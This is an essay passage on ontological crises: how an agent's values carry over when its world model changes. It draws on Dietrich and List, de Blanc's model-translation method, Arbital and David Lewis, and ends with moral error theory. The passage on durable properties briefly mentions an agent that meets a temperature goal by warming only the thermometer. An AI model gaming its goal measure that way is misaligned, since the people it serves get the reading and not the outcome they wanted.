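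The model gives indifference only with an extra assumption. In the 2012 paper, preferences are complete, so every option ranks level with itself, and the empty bundle must too. The 2016 framework does not require this, so Dietrich and List have to stipulate that the empty bundle ranks level with itself to explain Coco's choices. They make no such stipulation for Bonnie, who cares only about size. If "big", "medium" and "small" all turned out to apply to nothing, no fruit would meet the condition for being chosen, and her reasons structure would give no choice at all rather than indifference between fruits. That seems to describe a crisis better than indifference does, though it is no more useful to someone who has to act.

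A more serious problem is that a bundle can be empty for different reasons. The agent may have discovered that the world lacks what it cared about, or it may have defined its property too narrowly. Arbital describes an agent that counts only diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, and so values no diamonds in a universe where atoms have parts. Some people react similarly when they hear that everything consists of atoms, and wonder what room this leaves for love, or even for people. Arbital suggests that they do not know how to find the things they value in a description of atoms. If so, they should look for a better description of love, since they have no evidence that love does not exist. The formula treats these people the same way as the person who cares about ghosts, because it takes the application conditions as given.

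Universal indifference is also unstable when the agent is not quite certain of the new model. Suppose the agent gives the old model a probability of $p$, and all its salient properties are empty in the new one. By Dietrich and List's extension to uncertainty, every option has the same utility, $W(\emptyset)$, if the new model is true. The difference in expected utility between two options $x$ and $y$ is then

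$$p \times \big(u_{\text{old}}(x) - u_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$$

where $u_{\text{old}}$ gives their utilities if the old model is true. If $p$ is one in a million, the difference is tiny, but nothing else can outweigh it. The agent chooses exactly as if it were sure of the old model.

According to Arbital, an agent that cares only about fundamental carbon might ignore almost everything it believes about the world and concentrate on remote possibilities in which carbon is fundamental after all. One such possibility is a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer that simulates the quantum world the agent observes. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Similarly, a former believer whose only salient property was "willed by God" would keep attending church, no matter how unlikely she thought it was that God exists.

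A surviving property prevents a small probability from deciding the choice. Suppose the cake eater gives health a weight of 4, sweetness a weight of 3, and the theory of humours a probability of $p$. If she is sure that some cakes are sweet, the cake that was only healthy has an expected value of $4p$ and the one that was only sweet has a value of 3, so she chooses the healthy one only if $p$ is above 0.75. If she is sure that nothing is sweet, she chooses the healthy one whenever $p$ is above zero.

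So universal indifference is right for an agent if its application conditions express exactly what it cared about and it is certain that nothing meets them. This combination must be rare. An agent that finds itself indifferent between everything has more reason to suspect its application conditions and try to repair them than to choose at random.

### Whether properties outlast outcomes

Ranking properties would still be an improvement on ranking outcomes if properties usually survived changes that make a ranking of outcomes unusable. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent's utilities are assigned to squares of the old model, but the property of being at the right end still applies to exactly one square of the new model. A utility function over complete states of the world can lose all its inputs when the agent changes its mind about a single detail, while a ranking of property bundles is affected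 only if the change involves a salient property.

Many everyday properties seem very unlikely to dissolve. Quantum physics has not changed which fruits people can eat without tools or which will keep for a fortnight, because these properties depend on what a fruit does, not what it is made of. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that such concepts are not arbitrary. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what words might refer to, and different neural networks seem largely to arrive at the same internal representations. Even *The Pointers Problem* allows that "tree" refers to a real pattern, since an alien with a completely different world model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

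However, an agent can lose track of a property without discovering new physics. According to Arbital, an artificial agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its view of what they consist of. Its old definition might then fail to pick out anything in the new representation, even though the agent had learned nothing new about diamonds. On Dietrich and List's alternative reading of their model, property bundles are the options as the agent perceives them. Properties are then part of the agent's own picture of the world, so they are probably vulnerable to changes in it.

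The properties that people care about most may be among the less durable. *The Pointers Problem* points out that people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, although a real smile and a forced one can look the same. An observer needs a theory of what goes on inside people to tell whether someone is happy, and a better theory could split happiness into several things. "Smiles often" would survive that change more easily, but it is a poor substitute for what people wanted. Similarly, an agent that defines temperature by the thermometer reading will have no trouble with quantum physics, but it can reach its goal by warming only the thermometer.

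## Carrying a lost property over to the new world model

The cake eater who no longer believes in the humours may still think that a healthy cake would be best. To act on this, she has to decide which cakes now count as healthy. Her weighing relation doesn't settle that, because it ranks bundles but includes no rule for sorting cakes into them. She could translate her whole old world model into the new one, go on seeing cakes as she used to, look for whatever is closest to her old idea of health, or ask why she cared about health.

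### Translating one model into another

De Blanc's method translates the agent's whole model without singling out any properties. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state, and that state produces a sensory signal for the agent. In the old model, the matrix $T_0^x$ contains the probabilities that action $x$ leads from one state to another, and the matrix $A_0$ contains the probabilities that each state produces each signal. The corresponding matrices in the new model are $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

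The translation is a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a map $\psi$ in the other direction, and wants the two models to agree in two respects. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out there what an action would do and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold if it starts from an old state. And a state should produce the same signals as its counterparts in the other model. Let $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly $Q$ approximates $P$, added up over the columns of the two matrices. The best maps are those that minimise

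$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

De Blanc tried this on the corridor that turns out to have five squares instead of four. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step until it got stuck, which happened at several different places. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

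| New square, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end, as the signals alone show. On the old goal square the agent saw the right end, but on the new fourth square it sees neither end. A map that matched these two squares would predict a sight that never occurs on the fourth square, and $D$ gives that error an infinite penalty.

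The agent can reach the same answer without a map by using the property of being at the right end, because it can walk right until it sees the end. It can also rank the new squares without a map by using the property of being in the fourth square from the left, but it then selects a different square.

The map preserves one of the two properties for reasons that may have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose the programmers picked the old square because it was exactly three steps from a charger at the left end. The agent should then stand on the fourth square, but the map would still send it to the fifth. If the goal had been the old third square, the new fourth square would have a utility of 1 and the new middle square a utility of about 0.5, though "third from the left" would select only the middle square and "second from the right" only the fourth. The value of 0.5 arises because no old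 square corresponds to the new middle one, not because the agent is unsure which square it is standing on.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly restores the original state. This is true for the two ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and as each of its two neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

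The method can even fail when the model hasn't changed. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the model's structure, not on the names of the states. Suppose a robot lives in a flat with two rooms that look the same to it. Its only action is to go through the door between them, and it wants to be in the kitchen. A map that swaps the rooms predicts the effect of every action and every signal perfectly, so it scores as well as a map that keeps them in place, and the robot may end up wanting to be in the bedroom.

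De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It requires both models to have the same actions and signals, and it takes too much computation for large models. De Blanc also suggests that programmers might translate a goal into a family of models before they switch the agent on, so that it has a utility function for each model. This would prevent a crisis as long as the agent's later models all belong to that family.

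### Seeing the new world in the old way

Dietrich and List suggest a reading of their theory, the "double-ontology" reading, that has the same form as de Blanc's translation. There are two sets of options: the objective ones, as an outside observer would describe them, and the subjective ones, as the agent perceives them. In each context $C$, a perception function $p_C$ sends every objective option to a subjective one. The agent's preferences follow from her stable ranking of subjective options:

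$$x \succeq_C y \iff p_C(x) \geq p_C(y)$$

Someone who perceives a caffè latte and a flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may come to prefer one, although her ranking of drinks as she perceives them has not changed.

De Blanc's $\phi$ is a perception function of this kind, except that it is probabilistic. It maps states of the new model to states of the old one, which already have utilities. The cake eater could likewise keep her old ranking if she had a function that maps cakes as modern physiology describes them to cakes as she used to see them.

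Dietrich and List's function won't do this for her. In their model, $p_C(x)$ is the set of salient properties that $x$ has, and a change in what the agent finds salient doesn't change which cakes are healthy. One could let the function depend on her world model too, but then nothing restricts what it does. It could assign $\{H\}$ to carrot cake, chocolate cake or both, and the same weighing relation would yield preferences in every case. Dietrich and List say that fully applying their theory requires hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which contexts produce them and how the agent weighs bundles. If her world model has changed, an observer would also need a hypothesis about how she now perceives her options.

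Perhaps her brain already supplies the function. People who learn that apples consist of atoms still see apples. Whatever the world consists of, light from it reaches their eyes and their brains classify what they see. This process maps physical states to the everyday categories in which people have their preferences. On this view, learning physics does not change those preferences but shows what they were about all along.

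This explains why learning atomic theory rarely changes what people want to eat. But a brain classifies only what it encounters, while preferences also concern things the agent will never perceive, such as how a stranger will feel next year. Brains also make mistakes. A person who wants to eat a wax apple because she thinks it is real will want to correct her classification, and for that she needs some other standard for what counts as an apple. She can test the apple by biting into it, but it is much harder to say what the corresponding test would be for pain in an octopus.

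In practice people combine two models. Their preferences are about the persons and ordinary things in an everyday model, and they use a scientific model to predict particular events involving them. An anaesthetist can work out how much of a drug a patient needs without deciding which patterns of nerve firing are pain. Combining the models lets people benefit from new theories without translating their values into them. This works as long as the everyday categories still apply, but it gives little guidance about the duplicated traveller or about two minds that merge into one.

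One response is to avoid such cases. A comment on *Three responses to incorrect folk ontologies*, an essay on everyday concepts that turn out not to fit the world, argues that human abilities developed in a particular environment and can't be reliably extended to every other, so a powerful AI that acts for people should keep their environment good and mostly normal, where their preferences apply without revision. This seems prudent, but the AI would still have to judge which changes leave the environment normal in the ways people care about, which requires some of the understanding that the policy was meant to make unnecessary.

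### The nearest thing in the new model

The cake eater might instead look for something in modern physiology that is close enough to what she meant by health. In *Naming the Colours*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) explains how a word can still name something when some of the beliefs that gave it its meaning turn out to be false. When people introduce a term through a theory, they describe a role and claim that something fills it. The term then names whatever fills that role "or near enough".

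Lewis applies this to colour. In everyday thought, redness is the property of surfaces that typically causes people to have an experience of red. If physics finds that a certain way of reflecting light does this, redness is that way of reflecting light. The fit may be imperfect. For example, a brown expanse on a television screen can consist of pixels none of which is brown, though one might expect every part of it to be brown. Lewis calls things that fit imperfectly "imperfect deservers" of their names, and thinks they may deserve them well enough. But if a theory implied that colours disappear in the dark, or change with every change in the light, he would doubt that it was about colours at all.

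Believers in the humours also gave healthy food a role, which was to keep people free of disease by balancing four fluids. Some food does help keep people free of disease, though less reliably than they hoped. If that is close enough to the original role, the cake eater can stop believing in the four fluids and still count healthiness as a property of food.

It is seldom clear which beliefs belong to the role. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that nothing seems to decide which assumptions help to define a scientific term. This usually does no harm, because the term refers to the same thing either way. Sometimes it leaves the reference indeterminate, as seems to have happened with Newton's "mass", and people then have to refine the definition. In other cases nothing fits the role closely enough, and the term names nothing. Lewis's example in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*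 (1970) is "phlogiston", the substance that burning materials were supposed to give off.

A property can also fill the old role well without being worth caring about, as the north wind does for the family that wanted a contented ghost. An agent that uses Lewis's idea as a repair therefore has to know which parts of the role made the property valuable, and these may not be the parts that best identify what the word refers to.

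So is the repair a matter of meaning or of choice? In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis presents an argument for identifying mental states with states of the brain, which one can adapt to warmth:

1. Warmth is whatever fills a certain causal role, by the meaning of "warmth".
2. The disordered motion of particles fills that role, according to physics.
3. Warmth is therefore the disordered motion of particles.

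Lewis holds that if both premises are true, there is no choice about the conclusion. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which sets out an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same example but argues that there is a choice. Imagine people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not they can feel it. They picture particles bouncing around, find nothing lovely in the picture, and conclude that science has shown warmth doesn't exist. *Rescuing the utility function* replies that their emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth has no parts, and that nobody had good reason to expect physics to match that picture. If something they value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default feel the same way about what it consists of. They will then still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

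A confused person could become consistent in more than one way. She could value the motion of particles as she used to value warmth, or she could stop caring about warmth altogether. Either way, she would then be content to stay as she is, so wanting to be consistent gives her no reason to choose one over the other. To decide which she should choose, Arbital appeals to confused people's existing intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

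This disagrees with Lewis less than it seems to. His argument shows that there is warmth in the bath, but neither it nor the bather's weighing relation settles whether her salient property was "warm" or "warm in a universe where warmth is basic". Arbital suggests a useful test: what would she have valued if she had always known the facts and nobody had suggested that she panic? A child who learns early that heat is motion will hardly value a warm bath less. The test is less helpful for a former believer, since people who grow up without religion come to value many different things.

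Replacing a lost property with the nearest thing in the new world model can also be a mistake. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had a theory that caloric made warm things good. The closest thing to a flowing fluid in later physics might be electricity, but it would be absurd for them to start valuing electricity. Arbital recommends going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and connecting that feeling to the new physics. Similarly, someone who identified goodness with God's will and has stopped believing in God need not look for the being most like God.

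Going back every time would be a mistake. Arbital describes Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that everything she owns consists of atoms, some of which she exchanges with the air at every breath. She can decide that people can own atoms and not worry about the exchange. Her view of property didn't come from a false belief about atoms, so she has no error to undo.

### Why the property mattered

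To replace a property she has lost, an agent must know what she cared about before she made the error that led her to it, or why she cared about the property. Suppose the cake eater wanted to balance her humours because she thought this prevented illness. She can now ask which cakes help to prevent illness. Another woman wanted the same balance because her family had always eaten that way, so she may keep baking from her grandmother's recipes. Both ranked $\{H\}$ above the empty bundle, and their preferences may have agreed in every motivational state. We could not predict the difference from their weighing relations.

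Adding the deeper property to the bundles helps less than one might expect. Let $L$ be the property of preventing illness. If the cake eater thought that a cake prevents illness exactly when it balances the humours, then every cake she considered had both properties or neither. When both are salient, her preferences reveal only that

$$\{H, L\} > \emptyset$$

This is compatible with $H$ mattering because of $L$, with $L$ mattering because of $H$, and with each mattering for its own sake. Her old model rules out the bundles that would distinguish these possibilities. An observer could still ask her, preferably before she reads any physiology, whether she would want a balanced cake if it did nothing to prevent illness. But she has never had to compare such a bundle with anything, so her answer might be no more reliable than a first guess about the papaya.

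Repairing the preference requires knowing which deeper reason lay behind it, because different reasons call for different repairs. *Ontological Crises*, a 2018 blog post, describes a hypothetical AI whose programmer thought in terms of Newtonian physics, told it that only people who exist now matter morally, and then died. In relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about what is happening now in distant places. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a difference in speed of 30 kilometres per second, about the Earth's speed around the Sun, can shift the present by about 250 years. Two copies of the AI that agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether people there matter yet.

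The nearest substitute for "now" is probably the time on the AI's own clock. If the AI asks instead why the programmer cared about the present, the answer depends on the reason:

| Why only present people counted | Whom the AI should count |
|---|---|
| People are not real until one could in principle have observed them | Those whose births the AI could already have observed |
| The AI can still affect whether future people are born | Those whose births it can no longer affect |
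| The rule was a poor means to some other goal | Those whom the programmer would have counted after giving up the rule |

Someone born in that galaxy a million years ago counts under the second line but not under the first, because light from the birth has not arrived and the AI cannot affect it. The post expresses doubt that either reason explains why people hold the view. It favors the third line if the programmer would really have given up the rule, but calls it unsettling that anyone would then have so little control over the AI's ethics.

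A reason can also disappear with the old world model. If the cake eater wanted to avoid illness because she thought it was a punishment from God, and she no longer believes in God, she has to ask why she minded being punished. She may continue until she reaches a property that the new model includes. But she may instead reach a property that she valued for its own sake and that nothing has, which leaves her with no deeper reason, like the family that simply wanted the ghost to be happy. The repair therefore works only for properties that mattered because of something else.

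Falling back on deeper reasons may not always work. The deepest reasons could be very general, such as living a good life, but a goal that survives every discovery may also be too vague to rank two cakes. They could instead be feelings, such as feeling loved or secure, which discoveries in physics are unlikely to undermine. However, people want their friends to be happy, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. An agent who always fell back on feelings would have to treat that belief as a full replacement for its friends' happiness.

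LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum, gives loss of faith as a clear human example. This case is mild in one respect, since the former believer's new model may be the old one with God taken out. It still includes her neighbours, pleasure and pain. The more she cared about these things only because God did, the harder it is for her to rebuild her preferences.

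Reasons that rest on a mistake may still have led people to something good. Arbital points out that Christian theology seems to have helped turn people against slavery, through the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who discards the theology and starts again from raw feeling might not arrive at equal rights. Arbital leaves open three consistent policies, which are to keep explicit moral theories unless this requires an enormous stretch, to distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or to keep only the feelings that came before any theory. It also considers letting one person look at the results and choose the policy that doesn't horrify them, but objects that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people think little of a glorious death in battle.

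### When nothing is morally wrong

One possible loss that philosophers have discussed in detail comes from moral error theory, the view that all substantive moral claims are untrue. The usual source is J. L. Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. As Ridge explains in *Reinventing Ethics*, the orthodox reading is that Mackie thought ordinary moral judgments commit people to a strange kind of objective value, and that there is no plausible account of how anyone could know about it. Ridge defends a different reading and argues that it lets morality keep its authority. If error theory is true, the property of being morally wrong drops out of the world model, as the humours did, and people who cared about it have to decide what to do next.

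Abolitionists, such as the philosopher Richard Garner, recommend giving up moral judgment. In Dietrich and List's terms, they think "wrong" should stop being salient. Most people would still have plenty of preferences. Someone who hates to see animals in pain would go on avoiding cruelty without the thought that it is wrong. But she might start cheating on her taxes if only the thought that it was wrong had stopped her.

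In *Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism* (2005), Lewis considers correcting morality instead, and compares two theories that contained errors. Phlogiston was so central to phlogiston theory that nothing recognisable would survive its removal. The most ancient theory of sunrise was wrong that the sun moves upwards in an absolute direction, the same everywhere on Earth. But it also correctly described how the sun's angle above the horizon grows and shrinks, and this part explained shadows. Lewis thinks morality is more like the theory of sunrise. He adds that morality is too ill-defined for anyone to show that an error belongs to morality itself and not just to some moralists. A correction is thus easier to defend because of the same vagueness that makes it hard to say what is near enough to an old property.

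Lewis had already proposed a corrected property in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A scientific world model can contain these application conditions, though psychologists would have to find out what meets them. If people would value different things under ideal conditions, Lewis lets "we" refer to the largest group that includes the speaker and whose members agree, so two people could use "good" for different properties.

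Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge proposed in 2013 that error theorists could replace moral beliefs with judgments that express commitments. Calling theft wrong would then mean committing oneself against theft, without claiming that theft has any further property. The agent's salient property becomes "is a theft", which metaphysics does not threaten. But "wrong" also applied to acts nobody had thought of yet, whereas a list of commitments applies to a new kind of act only if the agent extends it. This repair can therefore bring back the problem that the fig posed for an agent with a ranking of old options.

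Jonas Olson argued in 2014 for keeping moral beliefs in daily life and setting them aside when doing philosophy. Dietrich and List's context-dependent perception function describes this proposal fairly well if we let it change which properties an option seems to have. An error theorist then perceives breaking a promise as wrong when a friend is waiting for her, and as neither right nor wrong in a seminar. The two contexts are harder to keep apart if she remembers the seminar while deciding whether to meet the friend.

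In his 2001 account of fictionalism, Richard Joyce proposes that people stop believing in morality and pretend that it is true. Lewis compares this to the way readers can talk at length about the Sherlock Holmes stories without asserting any of it, as long as everyone understands that the stories are fiction. A former believer could treat religion the same way, replacing "willed by God" with "willed by God according to scripture", a property that some evenings still have. The weighing relation can then stay as it was. But stories are incomplete, and scripture doesn't mention embryo freezing, so she may have to add to the story before she can use it to rank her options.

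She also needs a reason to care what the story implies. Joyce's reason is that the pretence preserves the practical benefits of morality. Lewis doubts that morality needs rescuing, but thinks Joyce makes an unexpectedly strong case. These benefits must appeal to something she still cares about, such as the trust of her neighbours. If she only ever cared about moral rightness, she has no reason to start pretending.
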